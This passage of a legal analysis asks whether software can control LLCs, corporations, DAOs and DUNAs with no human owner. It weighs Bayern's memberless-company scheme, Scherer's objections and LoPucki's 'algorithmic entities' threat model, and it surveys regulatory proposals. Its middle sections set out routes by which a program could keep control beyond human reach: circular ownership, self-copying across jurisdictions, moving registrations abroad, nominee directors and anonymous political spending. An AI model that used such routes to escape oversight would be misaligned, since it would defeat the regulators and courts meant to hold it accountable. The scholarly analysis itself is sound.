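The association must have at least 100 members, but the act's definition of a member does not prevent all of them from being LLCs. It defines a member as a "person" with a say in the association's policies or the choice of its administrators, and "person" includes corporations and other legal commercial entities. The act also does not list the loss of human control as a ground for dissolution. Ruth could therefore try forming a hundred companies, binding each to the program and having them join. This is only an inference from the act's wording,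 and a court could still dissolve the association.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) kept the minimum of 100 members. An association that falls below it normally becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association, if it meets the requirements for one. The changes took effect on 1 July 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*.

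### Who is needed, and who could end it

The table counts only people with a role in governing the organisation, so it leaves out contact persons and registered agents. "No" under formation means an existing company could be the founder, although a human must have formed the first company in the chain. The German, Swiss and British entries reflect the law in 2017.

| Structure | Human needed at formation? | Human needed afterwards? | Who could end it |
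|---|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC | No | No, if Bayern's reading is right | State authorities; otherwise the statute itself, once the waiting period runs out |
| Two LLCs that own each other | No | No, unless a court disregards the circle | State authorities; each company as the other's member, which in practice means the program |
| LLC with veto gates | No | Not strictly, but Bayern's main examples use human members | State authorities; a court at a member's request, though rarely; the members, if enough of them ever agreed |
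| German GmbH without members | Yes, a director | Yes, a director | On the prevailing view it must dissolve after a transitional period |
| Swiss stock corporation or limited liability company | Yes, a director or managing officer | Yes, and at least one shareholder or member, who may be a company | Its shareholders or members; a court |
| Swiss foundation | Yes, the trustees | Yes, normally at least three trustees | The supervising authority or a court |
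| British company | Yes, a director | Yes, a director | Its shareholders; a court, for example at a creditor's request; the registrar |
| British LLP with two companies as members | No, apart from any directors those companies need | The same | Its members; a court, for example at a creditor's request; the registrar |
| British LLP whose members have left | No, apart from any directors its founding companies need | No, but it cannot meet its filing duties | A court at a creditor's request; the registrar |
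| Wyoming DAO under the 2022 rules | No, but a human must control it | Yes, at least one in control | A majority of its members; a court at the request of any interested party, if a ground for dissolution exists |
| Wyoming DUNA | Apparently not, if 100 companies join | Apparently not | Its members, under its own rules or by vote; a court |

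## The objection that courts would not allow it

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, thinks Bayern's procedure fails when the founder resigns. He expects a court would rule that the storage company had to find a new member soon after Ruth left, or else close. He argued this in three posts on the blog Law and AI in May and June 2017, which dealt separately with New York law and the uniform act, and again in a Nevada Law Journal article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018).

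LLC statutes give members a role at every stage of a company's life. Members agree on its rules, run it or choose who does, and normally share what is left when it closes. On this view, the clauses on the loss of the last member provide a grace period for finding a new one, and Bayern is wrong to read them as permission to have no members at all. When a sole owner dies, for example, her family may need a few months to decide who will take over, and it would be wasteful for the business to collapse in the meantime. If nobody takes over, the winding up begins.

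Courts start with a statute's words, but if those are ambiguous, they also consider how the clause fits the rest of the statute and what the legislature was trying to achieve. Scherer also calls Bayern's result absurd, which could justify rejecting it even if the words seemed to allow it. That standard is hard to meet because judges seldom set clear words aside.

A more modest objection might be stronger. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court said that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make fundamental changes through minor provisions. The maxim concerns federal statutes, but a state judge could reason the same way. Letting software control property with no human owner would be a large change, and a deadline for replacing a dead owner is an unlikely place to make it. Even Gervais and Nay, who think the gap is real,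 wrote in Technical.ly that legislators probably were not thinking of AI. Their example of a company without members is one whose partners have all died.

The objection also draws on a common intuition that people control companies. According to an essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, people can reassure themselves that "humans are pulling the levers" of a corporation, even though the law treats it as a person. A memberless LLC run by a program would not offer that reassurance.

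### New York

New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer infers that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires". The dissolution section supplies such a context, because a company can survive for 180 days after its last member leaves and before a new one joins.

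Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner had a similar disagreement in 2012 about partnerships, which a uniform act defines as associations of "two or more persons". Hillman argued that a partnership must therefore dissolve when only one partner remains. Weidner, who had been the official reporter for the act, answered that Hillman was asking the definition "to do too much", because the act had separate rules on how partnerships break up.

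Bayern cites this exchange in his favour, but it supports him less in New York than he suggests. If the dissolution rules decide the matter, New York dissolves a company that has no members unless the last member's representative arranges for a successor. Scherer can fairly say that this exception, which concerns only successors, does not cover a company that does not intend to find one.

His argument from pronouns is much weaker. In the first post, he concluded that managers must be human because the New York statute refers to a manager as "him or her". In the article, he called the wording a "legislative Freudian slip" that showed what the legislature intended. But the definitions published by the New York State Senate also describe a payment to a member "in his or her capacity as a member", and companies have been members of other New York companies for decades. A law review article, *Do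 AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, says current law allows legal persons to manage firms that are not corporations.

Two recent rulings create a different problem for Ruth. According to the law firm SGR Law (2025), a New York appeals court held in *Wythe Berry LLC v. Goldman* (2024) and *Gurney-Goldman v. Sol Goldman Investments LLC* (2025) that an operating agreement does not bind an LLC unless the company itself has signed it. If Ruth had signed only for herself, the promise to follow the program might bind nobody after she left. She could solve this by also signing for the company, but a founder who copied an ordinary single-owner agreement could easily overlook this step.

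### The uniform act

The uniform act fits Bayern's argument better because it does not define an LLC by its members. Scherer relies instead on the act's management rules, arguing that only members and managers can run an LLC. The uniform act and Arizona's statute each define both a manager and a member as a "person" (State Bar of Arizona, 2024), so a program is neither.

Bayern answers that the act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so the label "member-managed" does not prove that a company has any members. This refutes the argument from labels, but it does not show who acts for the company after Ruth has gone. Bayern relies entirely on the operating agreement for that.

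Scherer also argues that the agreement cannot control when a company must dissolve, because the act does not expressly allow it to. Bayern has the better argument here, because the ninety-day period is not on the act's list of mandatory rules.

A critic could make a stronger argument from the definition of an operating agreement. The Wisconsin Legislature's analysis of a bill to update that state's LLC law describes an operating agreement as the agreement "of all the members of an LLC, including a sole member", and adds that an LLC cannot exist without one. After Ruth resigns, the company has no members to be party to such an agreement. If the agreement lapsed when she resigned, the clause that removed the ninety-day limit lapsed too, and the company would dissolve after ninety days.

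Bayern's side has a reasonable answer. The uniform act, unlike the New York rulings, binds the company to the operating agreement whether or not the company has agreed to it. Because the agreement binds the company directly, it could outlast the member who wrote it, as the company's server contracts would. But no clause clearly settles the point, and a judge who thought the arrangement improper could use the definition against it.

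The drafting history partly supports both sides. Carter Bishop, one of the act's two reporters, wrote in 2009 that companies formed without members had "attracted considerable debate" before the drafters allowed them. North Carolina removed a requirement that an LLC start with at least one member. Bayern points out that Virginia sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves. This supports his argument that the drafters had such companies in mind.

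Minnesota's version of the ninety-day rule is a bigger problem for his argument, because the ninety days can start only after the company has had its first member. The legislature let a new company wait indefinitely for a member but set a deadline for a company that had lost all its members. The fact that a lawyer may keep an unused company without members is weak evidence that a trading company can operate without them forever.

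### What Scherer concedes

Scherer accepts that an AI could in effect control an LLC through cross-ownership, where Alder and Birch are each other's only member and both follow the program. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, takes a similar position in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He regards companies controlled by algorithms as a serious danger. He calls Bayern's claim that LLCs can exist without members "questionable with respect to both statutes", but accepts that two companies owning each other would work.

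If they are right, Scherer's objection would rule out one version of the technique. Ruth would have to form and maintain two companies and pay the fees for both, but the program would end up with the same control.

The concession also exposes a tension in Scherer's position. Alder and Birch satisfy a definition that requires one or more persons, because each has a member that the law recognises as a person. But they do not satisfy the idea that a human being should ultimately be in charge. A court that accepted the argument from definitions would have to accept the circle of ownership, whereas one that accepted his argument from purpose might go further than he does and disregard the circle.

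### Whether novelty is a reason to refuse

Bayern's general answer rests on the one-person company, which was also once controversial. In 1953 Bernard Cataldo thought it "most doubtful" that the corporation was ever meant for a single owner, but he found that courts had generally approved such companies.

The history of the one-person company does weaken the argument from purpose, since judges knew that the statutes envisaged several owners and mostly did not insist on them. But statutes that mentioned several founders usually did not say what happened if one person ended up with all the shares, so judges who approved the one-person company were deciding a question the wording left open. LLC statutes do cover the loss of the last member, and at least by default they require dissolution. Bayern is therefore asking courts in New York and Delaware to interpret the statutes so that an existing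 rule does not apply.

He also argues that using software to run a company without members is not absurd, since neither feature is absurd alone. Software already schedules pay rises and accepts online orders. He imagines a memberless organisation that uses software to award grants to people who produce verified mathematical proofs, and asks why a court would object merely because nobody holds a vote. That example is harder to dismiss than a robot buying houses. Still, where the law already lets property serve a purpose rather than an owner, as in charitable trusts, it makes trustees and public officials responsible for protecting that purpose, and Ruth's company would have no equivalent.

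Bayern also notes that scholars have debated legal personhood for software for decades, and that in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. This shows that the idea is respectable, but not that an American legislature had already adopted it. A proposal to create a new status also suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not provide one.

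### Whether judges could draw a line

If a court ruled that every LLC needs a member, the founder could comply by appointing a thousand strangers who could never agree on anything, or by keeping one member whose powers the operating agreement had removed. Bayern argues that courts have no principled reason to prohibit a company with no members but accept one whose members are powerless.

A judge would not need to find such a principle, because the legislature has already distinguished companies with one member from companies with none. That requirement may be easy to get around, but courts enforce many rules of that sort. For example, a will signed before one witness can fail where the law requires two, even if the second witness would have signed without reading it.

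The comparison is more useful to Bayern as an argument about what a ruling would achieve. Requiring a member who does nothing would protect nobody, so a judge might see little reason to stretch doubtful wording to require one. This argument matters most under the uniform act, where the wording is doubtful, and much less in New York, where the ordinary reading of the statute already requires a successor.

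A nominal member is also not quite the same as no member, since somebody would at least have the legal standing to complain.

### Whether one permissive state is enough

Founders can choose where to form their companies, so an adverse ruling in New York would not stop Ruth from forming hers in Iowa. Bayern cites *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that only the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs. The dispute arose because California law would have given some shareholders of a Delaware corporation an extra vote on a merger.

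In that case, however, a Delaware court was protecting a Delaware company from another state's rules. Ruth would need a New York judge to accept an Iowa company that New York law would have dissolved. The definition of a foreign LLC refers to "the persons who are entitled" to receive distributions of the company's assets. If the operating agreement gave nobody that right, her opponent could argue that New York's provisions on foreign LLCs did not cover the company. Bayern would reply, as he does elsewhere, that so much should not depend on a definition.

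Founders would also have to know which state was permissive, and until a court has ruled, even a careful founder risks choosing a state whose judges later side with Scherer. A legislature could remove the uncertainty by expressly permitting such companies. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins has discussed Argentine legislation on "non-human corporations" and says the questions of sanctions, accountability and governance remain unanswered. It is also unclear whether an American court would recognise such a company.

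Even so, this is one of Bayern's better replies. Scherer's objection fails if a court in even one of the states a founder might choose agrees with Bayern.

### Who could bring the case

Bayern thinks a dispute would reach a judge only after the company had done substantial business. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and go to court. Bayern asks what dissolving the LLC would accomplish, and whether the seller would get the house back and also keep the money, or the state would auction the house.

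By Bayern's own account, a dissolved company still owns its property. A ruling against the company would therefore end its future business but leave its past transactions, including the sale, in place. This gives a judge less reason to hesitate than Bayern suggests.

His argument is stronger when he asks what claim the neighbours would have. Disliking a neighbouring owner is not a legal injury. LLC statutes do not let the general public apply for dissolution, and a memberless company has no member who could apply. Several other people could still bring its status before a court.

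Delaware's Attorney General can ask a court to cancel a company's certificate for abuse of its powers, without having to show that the company owes anybody money. But the state would have to persuade the judge that operating without members was itself an abuse, or find some other misconduct. American law also has an older procedure, quo warranto, in which the government challenges a company's right to exercise the powers of a company. The secretary of state's power to dissolve companies administratively is less useful here because, under the uniform act, it covers failures such as unpaid fees, missing reports and the lack of a registered agent, which a competent program could avoid.

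A creditor, such as a server firm with an unpaid bill, can sue, win a judgment and have the company's property seized, but under the uniform act it cannot ask for dissolution merely because it is owed money. Creditors with large enough unpaid claims can also force the company into bankruptcy, where a court-appointed trustee can take control of its assets from the program. That normally takes three creditors, or one if the company has fewer than twelve.

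None of this requires a creditor to argue that the company ended when Ruth left. A creditor usually wants the company to exist, because the company holds the money. If it had no money, the creditor might prefer to pursue Ruth personally, but a finding that the company had dissolved would not by itself make her liable, because under the uniform act the company's debts remain its own after it dissolves.

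If a dissolved company has no members, the uniform act first lets the last member's legal representative wind it up. If that person does not act and nobody else is appointed, someone with a right to payouts can ask a court to supervise the winding up. Ruth would keep such a right by default after resigning, and her heirs could inherit it. If the company had grown rich, they would have a financial reason to argue that it had dissolved long ago. A founder could prevent this by giving up all payouts in the operating agreement, which would also remove the people most likely to bring a test case.

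If the storage company sued a customer for unpaid fees, the customer could respond that the company no longer had any right to sue. A defendant can raise this objection without being a member or a creditor, which Bayern's discussion of standing leaves out.

The defence would probably fail even if Scherer were right about dissolution. He wrote that a dissolved corporation could not sue to enforce its old rights, relying on a 1934 ruling by a New York appeals court, *MacAffer v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, which called dissolution "utter extinction and obliteration". Bayern points out that New York's highest court reversed the ruling the following year, and that modern statutes let dissolved corporations and LLCs sue. The customer would therefore owe the fees whether or not the company had dissolved. Judges often avoid questions that would not change the outcome, so the question of dissolution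 might remain open through many ordinary lawsuits.

### Blockchain organisations in court

Courts have dealt with organisations that claimed to run on software, though the leading cases involved DAOs that had not registered as companies. If a group does business without registering, a court may treat it as an unincorporated association or a general partnership, depending on the facts. Partners in a general partnership are personally liable for its debts.

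*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* concerned software that let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. An ordinary LLC, bZeroX, ran it until 2021, when the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO whose digital token holders could vote on how to run the business. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, sued the DAO in San Francisco for offering trades illegally and failing to register. The CFTC settled separately with bZeroX and the founders, who agreed to a $250,000 penalty.

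The DAO had no office to which the CFTC could deliver court papers, so the agency sent them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. It later served the founders too, as token holders. Judge William Orrick accepted this as valid service and held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared to defend the case, so in June 2023 he entered a default judgment against the DAO itself, not against each person who had voted. The judgment imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website shut down.

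*Samuels v. Lido DAO* went further towards making participants pay. Lido lets customers pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards from the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued the DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same federal court, ruled that the facts Samuels alleged could make Lido a general partnership under California law. He let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, which had allegedly taken part in running it, and dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures, whose alleged role was too slight. This was an early ruling on whether the case could continue, so it did not establish that the three firms were liable.

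Both judges fitted an unfamiliar organisation into an existing legal category instead of declaring that the organisation did not exist. This partly supports Bayern's belief that courts can adapt. It also suggests that courts will not let software shield an organisation from regulators or investors. *Ooki DAO* confirms his warning that an organisation that ignores a lawsuit will lose it.

The cases offer much less guidance on Ruth's company. Humans voted in both DAOs, so neither judge had to decide whether an organisation could exist without humans. In *Lido*, their participation was the reason they might have to pay. Neither DAO had filed a certificate to form an LLC, but Ruth's company would have one on the public register. If a court refused to treat her company as an LLC, the judge could not easily call it a partnership, because a partnership needs at least two persons and the company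 would have none. The judge would have to look back to Ruth, who might have left years earlier, or treat the company as dissolved but still in existence until somebody wound it up.

### Companies that lost their last member

The bankruptcy case *In re Modanlo* (2006) is closer to the statutory question. Nader Modanlo, the only member of a Delaware LLC, had filed for bankruptcy, which ended his membership under Delaware's default rules. A bankruptcy court in Maryland allowed his bankruptcy trustee to take his place, continue the company and take control of it.

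The outcome fits Scherer's account, since the court used the statute to put a successor in charge. But the dispute was over who would control the company, not whether it could continue without any members. When a sole member dies or goes bankrupt, an heir, executor or trustee usually wants to take over. No court appears to have ruled on an LLC whose last member left deliberately, with an operating agreement meant to keep anyone from replacing her.

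### What a test case would have to decide

Scherer's reading is better supported in New York, and probably in Delaware, because both statutes make the company's survival depend on a successor. Under the uniform act, Bayern's reading fits the text better. A judge who gave more weight to the act's purpose could reasonably disagree, but would have to explain why founders may extend the ninety-day limit to ten years but may not remove it.

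The clearest test would be a case in a uniform-act state, after the ninety days had passed, whose result depended on whether the company had dissolved. Ruth's heirs might, for example, claim the company's savings. The judge would have to decide whether the agreement could remove the ninety-day limit for a company that was not looking for a successor, and whether the agreement still bound the company once it had no members. Even if the judge answered yes to both, the heirs could still argue that a program's orders do not count as acts of a company that has no member or manager to carry them out.

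If the heirs won, the court would have to decide who received the money and the program. The uniform act's default rules favour former members, but an operating agreement that gave nobody a right to payouts would leave no obvious recipient. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, suggests that an AI system that can be traced to its creator should generally belong to the creator, and that one that cannot be traced should often go to whoever first takes control of it. That rule would return the storage program to Ruth or her heirs.

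## The warning that the gap is wider than the LLC and cannot be closed by one state

LoPucki is less concerned than Scherer with whether the storage company would survive Ruth's resignation. He already accepts that software could control a company through cross-ownership. He argues that an algorithm can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company, not only LLCs, in most countries, and that no state could prevent this on its own. LoPucki thinks such companies would greatly increase the threat that AI poses to humanity, whereas Bayern saw few drawbacks and wanted to let people experiment with them.

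He calls them algorithmic entities. A company counts as one only if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm but must no longer be able to modify it. If Ruth resigned but kept a password that let her update the storage program, her company would not qualify.

### What a company gives to a program

A program can do plenty of harm without a company. LoPucki gives the example of one that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. But once it has the money, it needs an identity to rent property, open a bank account or sue a supplier who cheats it. It could pretend to be human, but that is fraud, somebody might discover it at any time, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person they are dealing with.

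A company would give the program a lawful identity. Businesspeople are used to companies whose representatives change, so the program could hire people to appear for it without revealing that no human was in charge.

LoPucki expects some people to set up such companies to fund terrorism, support a cause, or control how their money is spent after their death in ways that inheritance law does not allow. A few would do it out of curiosity. A founder might also hope to escape blame. If she set a program to maximise profit, gave up control of it, and it then committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended the crime, though they could still charge her with recklessness.

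LoPucki predicts that algorithmic entities would do best in crime, because nobody can imprison them. Bayern had argued in 2015 that a single willing human collaborator could already give a program almost everything that a company without humans would. LoPucki replies that even an unscrupulous collaborator usually refuses to do some things, and the police can threaten that person with prison. A program is also easier to copy than a human, and it can form a second company and install a copy of itself there. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware would register a company within an hour for $1,000. Each company is a separate legal person, so a court could close one without affecting the others.

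He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program with a company in all ten could expect one to survive on average. But if the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one survivor would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and it would be lower if legislatures copied each other.

LoPucki gives no example of an algorithmic entity that had committed a crime, so all of this is prediction. His point about copying is the best supported, because it follows from how software and company registration work. Whether a program would be ruthless depends on how people build it.

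### Corporations, partnerships and foreign companies

Bayern thought software could not run an ordinary corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki noticed that Delaware's statute lets a corporation's founding certificate provide otherwise. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that gave it no board and made BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware accepted the certificate and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing.

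This is one of the few things in the debate that somebody has tried. Delaware's filing office did not object, but it does not decide whether an arrangement is valid. LoPucki also does not report that an algorithm ever ran the corporation.

He removes the remaining humans by having two corporations manage each other. The subsidiary issues all its shares to the parent, and the parent issues none. Delaware's restriction on circular voting does not prevent this, because the parent controls the subsidiary through a management contract and does not need to vote. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a sole shareholder can abolish the board, and that shareholder can be another company that the algorithm already controls. The same technique works for partnerships, since all the partners can be companies.

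Companies listed on a stock exchange are harder to control secretly. Anyone who controls more than 5 per cent of a listed American company's shares must disclose their identity and voting power. LoPucki concludes that an algorithm could hide its control of such a company only through securities fraud.

He also examined eight foreign jurisdictions, which he chose for their variety. The table gives his findings as of 2018.

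| Company form | Can two companies own each other? | Human required? | Can the company change country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weakly prohibited | No | Yes, by selling its assets to a new company |
| British company | No | One director | Yes, with limits |
| Chinese limited liability company | Yes | One director and one supervisor | No |
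| German GmbH | Yes | One director | Yes, with limits |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | One representative | No |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners | Yes, in two steps |
| Swiss limited liability company | No | One managing director | Yes |

None of the eight allows a company without members, and six require at least one human. LoPucki argues that the human need not decide anything. In India, for example, the designated partners mainly have to file documents and pay any penalties. Professional "nominee directors" will follow instructions for a fee, and a newspaper investigation found two people each listed as director of more than 4,000 companies. An algorithm that controlled the shares could dismiss any director who disobeyed.

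This weakens the claim that algorithms could control such companies lawfully. LoPucki himself says that directors everywhere must act in the company's interests, and that the law almost everywhere forbids shareholders from dictating to them. He also cites a German rule that makes shareholders liable for damage if they knowingly leave management to someone who is not allowed to be a director. His case is strong for the United States, but in much of the rest of the world it depends on directors ignoring their duties without being caught.

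### Moving a company out of reach

If Delaware banned algorithmic entities after the storage company had registered there, the company could form a new company elsewhere, sell it all its assets and dissolve. It could also merge with a foreign company, or convert into one if both legal systems allowed it. The servers and customers would stay where they were. Delaware and Nevada also let a company from abroad register with them while it continues to exist under its original law, which gives it a second legal home if the first adopts unfavorable laws. Six of the eight jurisdictions LoPucki examined offered at least one way for a company to move in and one way to move out.

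A country often has to accept a company that does business there but was formed under another country's law. In *Centros* (1999), Danish authorities had refused to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, because its owners were avoiding Denmark's minimum capital rules. The European Court of Justice held that the refusal broke European law.

Moving a company's registration does not move its property, however. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any company property on its territory and set conditions for doing business there, but he says governments have generally chosen not to regulate foreign companies in this way. An American state can exclude companies formed elsewhere only if doing so does not interfere with interstate commerce. That limit would matter a great deal for an online storage service with customers across the country.

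### Not knowing who is in charge

Even a worldwide ban would achieve little if governments could not tell which companies had algorithms in charge. LoPucki points out that the people a Delaware corporation must name, such as its registered agent and contact person, need not know who controls it. A founder can also buy a ready-made "shelf" company from a seller who keeps no record of the sale. If one company owns another, investigators have to follow the chain of ownership from country to country, and it may end in a country that does not record owners. A company run by an algorithm would therefore look no more suspicious than many others.

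The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has long told its members to ensure that authorities can identify companies' beneficial owners. The United States had agreed to this, but by 2018 a bill to require it had been before Congress for nine years. American disclosure rules have since changed, so this is the most dated part of LoPucki's account.

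LoPucki thinks that making companies name their beneficial owners is probably the best way to detect algorithmic entities, though he did not consider the reform viable at the time. A beneficial owner is by definition a human being, so an algorithmic entity would have to admit that it had none or lie. If it lied, investigators could check whether the person it named really ran the company. He cites a study in which investigators said that front men usually confess when the police arrive.

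### Competition for registrations

Governments earn money by registering companies. In 2004, the fees and taxes corporations paid to register made up 27 per cent of Delaware's budget, according to LoPucki. More than a million businesses are now registered there, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. A founder can register a company in a state or country without doing business there, so a government that adds restrictions may lose registrations to one that does not.

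Many American scholars approve of this competition because they think it produces laws that suit businesses and investors. LoPucki thinks that companies would prefer not to be regulated, and that governments competing for them will end up with "no meaningful regulation at all". Bayern remarks that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes. LoPucki replies that, because of this competition, a legislature would be reluctant to do so, and that founders would register somewhere else if it did.

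He thinks that preventing algorithmic entities, or controlling them, would take four changes:

- Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them.
- The law would prohibit algorithms from controlling companies.
- Every company would have to reveal its beneficial owners.
- Governments would trace international payments automatically and in real time.

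LoPucki doubts that governments will manage this before algorithmic entities become wealthy and powerful. Criminals and tax evaders benefit from secret ownership, privacy advocates oppose disclosure, and Delaware officials have argued that disclosure would discourage investment. The Delaware Supreme Court has held that the US Constitution requires the internal affairs doctrine, which would make it harder for one state to impose its rules on another state's companies. Since *Citizens United* (2010), companies have had a constitutional right to spend money on elections. Algorithmic entities could therefore pay, probably anonymously, for campaigns against their own regulation.

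Some evidence in his own article suggests that he is too pessimistic. European Union countries too compete for registrations, yet they had recently begun to require companies to disclose their beneficial owners. They acted through a common directive, so no member state had to act alone. This supports his view that a single state can do little, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that reform is almost impossible.

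### Whether the danger changes the argument

Bayern's 2019 essay addresses the prediction that courts would block these companies out of fear that robots would take over the world. He answers by distinguishing what the statutes mean from whether they are wise. A judge who thinks algorithmic entities are dangerous has a reason to want a different statute, but this belief is not evidence of what the current one means.

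This is a good reply to anyone who expects judges to solve the problem, but it does not answer LoPucki, who agrees with Bayern that the law allows algorithms to control companies but disagrees about whether legislatures could change it. Bayern's argument about the willing collaborator is more relevant here, because if a paid stranger can give a program nearly the same powers, a ban on companies without humans would remove only part of the danger.

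### Whether states are racing to the bottom

*Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* (Blaszczyk, 2024) rejects LoPucki's prediction that states would compete by relaxing their rules. Blaszczyk found that the special statutes for blockchain organisations in Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont are stricter than ordinary LLC law. Tennessee dissolves an organisation that approves no proposals or takes no action for a year, and requires that someone be able to amend its smart contracts. Vermont requires a company to describe its purpose, say how decentralised it is and adopt procedures for security breaches. A founder who wants fewer rules can form an ordinary Delaware LLC, and lawyers have advised blockchain projects to do so.

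Few blockchain organisations seem to have registered under the special statutes. Blaszczyk counts several hundred registrations under Wyoming's statute, when one tracking website listed more than 19,000 such organisations worldwide. Some of the rest had registered as other kinds of company, and others avoided registration because they hoped to stay beyond the law's reach. He accepts that nobody has yet done a proper quantitative study.

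He also relies on a 2002 article by Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar, who argued that no state except Delaware makes a serious effort to attract public corporations. If the same is true of LLCs, most states would lose little by restricting them, and LoPucki would have one less reason to expect legislatures to refuse.

But in his main argument, Blaszczyk concedes much of what worries LoPucki. He says there is no race because the ordinary LLC has already removed most of the restrictions. That offers little reassurance to someone who fears algorithmic entities, since a founder who wants one can use the ordinary LLC today.

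States' actions since 2018 fit LoPucki's account of their motives better than his prediction about the results. Tennessee's legislators hoped to attract blockchain businesses as Delaware had attracted LLCs. In 2026, a committee in Delaware drafted a bill for companies managed by AI agents. State senator Stephanie Hansen said in Delaware News that testing AI in corporate governance would put "Delaware ahead of other states", but the draft requires each company to have a named owner. Wyoming allowed algorithms to manage blockchain LLCs in 2021 and withdrew that permission a year later, although its 2024 statute for nonprofit associations does not require human control. Utah and Idaho have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, but in Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company rather than the AI.

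States have therefore competed for this business mostly by offering official recognition with conditions attached. This is evidence against a race to ever looser rules, but it does not show that a state could close the gap alone. When Wyoming tightened its rules for blockchain organisations, anyone who disliked them could still use its ordinary LLC. A better test would be to count how many companies left a state that required human control of every LLC.

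## The case for a supervised company form with a named owner

A legislature could recognise companies run by AI and make an identifiable owner responsible for each one. Gervais and Nay (2023) argued for recognition in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an essay in *Science*. They argued that the legal system might be readier for AI agents (software that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) than many people believed. They described companies that no human directs as a possible new "species" of legal subject.

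They preferred "wrapping" AI in legal form to banning the development of powerful AI. A company gives injured people something to sue. They also wanted developers to build legal rules into AI agents and to train other AI systems to check that the agents comply.

Being able to sue a company is of little use if it has no money and nobody else is answerable for it. Two proposals from 2026, one academic and one from Delaware, therefore add an owner.

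### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the difficulty of working out which AI system did something. In an example set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents report that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection.

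Arbel and colleagues propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI systems run. Like Bayern's LLC, it would be a legal person, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. It would work as follows:

1. The owner gives the A-corp's secure digital certificate to an AI system that acts as its manager.
2. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to a fixed sum.
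3. A contract or payment counts as the A-corp's own only if it carries the certificate.
4. If something goes wrong, the certificate identifies the A-corp and therefore its owners, who could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. They do not think it is enough, because owners will not see most of what their AI systems do. The law would also need to penalise the systems directly, for example by taking their assets. To do that, it would need a way to tell one group of systems from another, which they call "thick" identity.

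They expect thick identity to develop by itself. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and A-corps would hold both. The systems in charge of an A-corp would therefore have a reason to give authority only to systems that shared their goals. A-corps whose systems chose badly would lose their assets and fail. The survivors would each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, and would avoid breaking the law when the penalty would outweigh the gain.

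The link to an owner is close to existing practice, but the rest of the argument is a forecast about how future AI systems would behave. The certificate also works better for contracts than for secret wrongdoing, because a supplier can insist on seeing it, but an agent can break into a network without presenting one. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would be insufficient and discuss making A-corps compulsory, whereas Delaware's proposal is voluntary.

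### One owner and an AI manager

In July 2025, Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft legislation for a regulatory sandbox (State of Delaware, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*). In a sandbox, businesses test something under supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the sandbox and a new type of company for it, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

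Under § 81-401, an AIC may have only one member, which can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. An AIC's public certificate of formation must name the member, whereas an LLC's need not. However, only entities can apply to the sandbox, so Ruth could not own an AIC in her own name during the trial. She would need to own it through a Delaware company, say Alder LLC, and the public would then see Alder's name and not necessarily hers.

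Section 81-301 puts an AI agent in charge of the AIC. The draft counts the agent as a person for this purpose, whereas under Delaware's LLC statute it is doubtful whether an AI agent counts as one. The agent must document every action in a signed record. If the AIC has no agent, the member must run the business and appoint another within 30 days.

The member can change the agent's training and abilities and, by default, dissolve the company at any time. It also owes the company duties of loyalty and care, but it is unclear who would enforce them while the company was trading, because § 81-702 lets only the member sue in the AIC's name.

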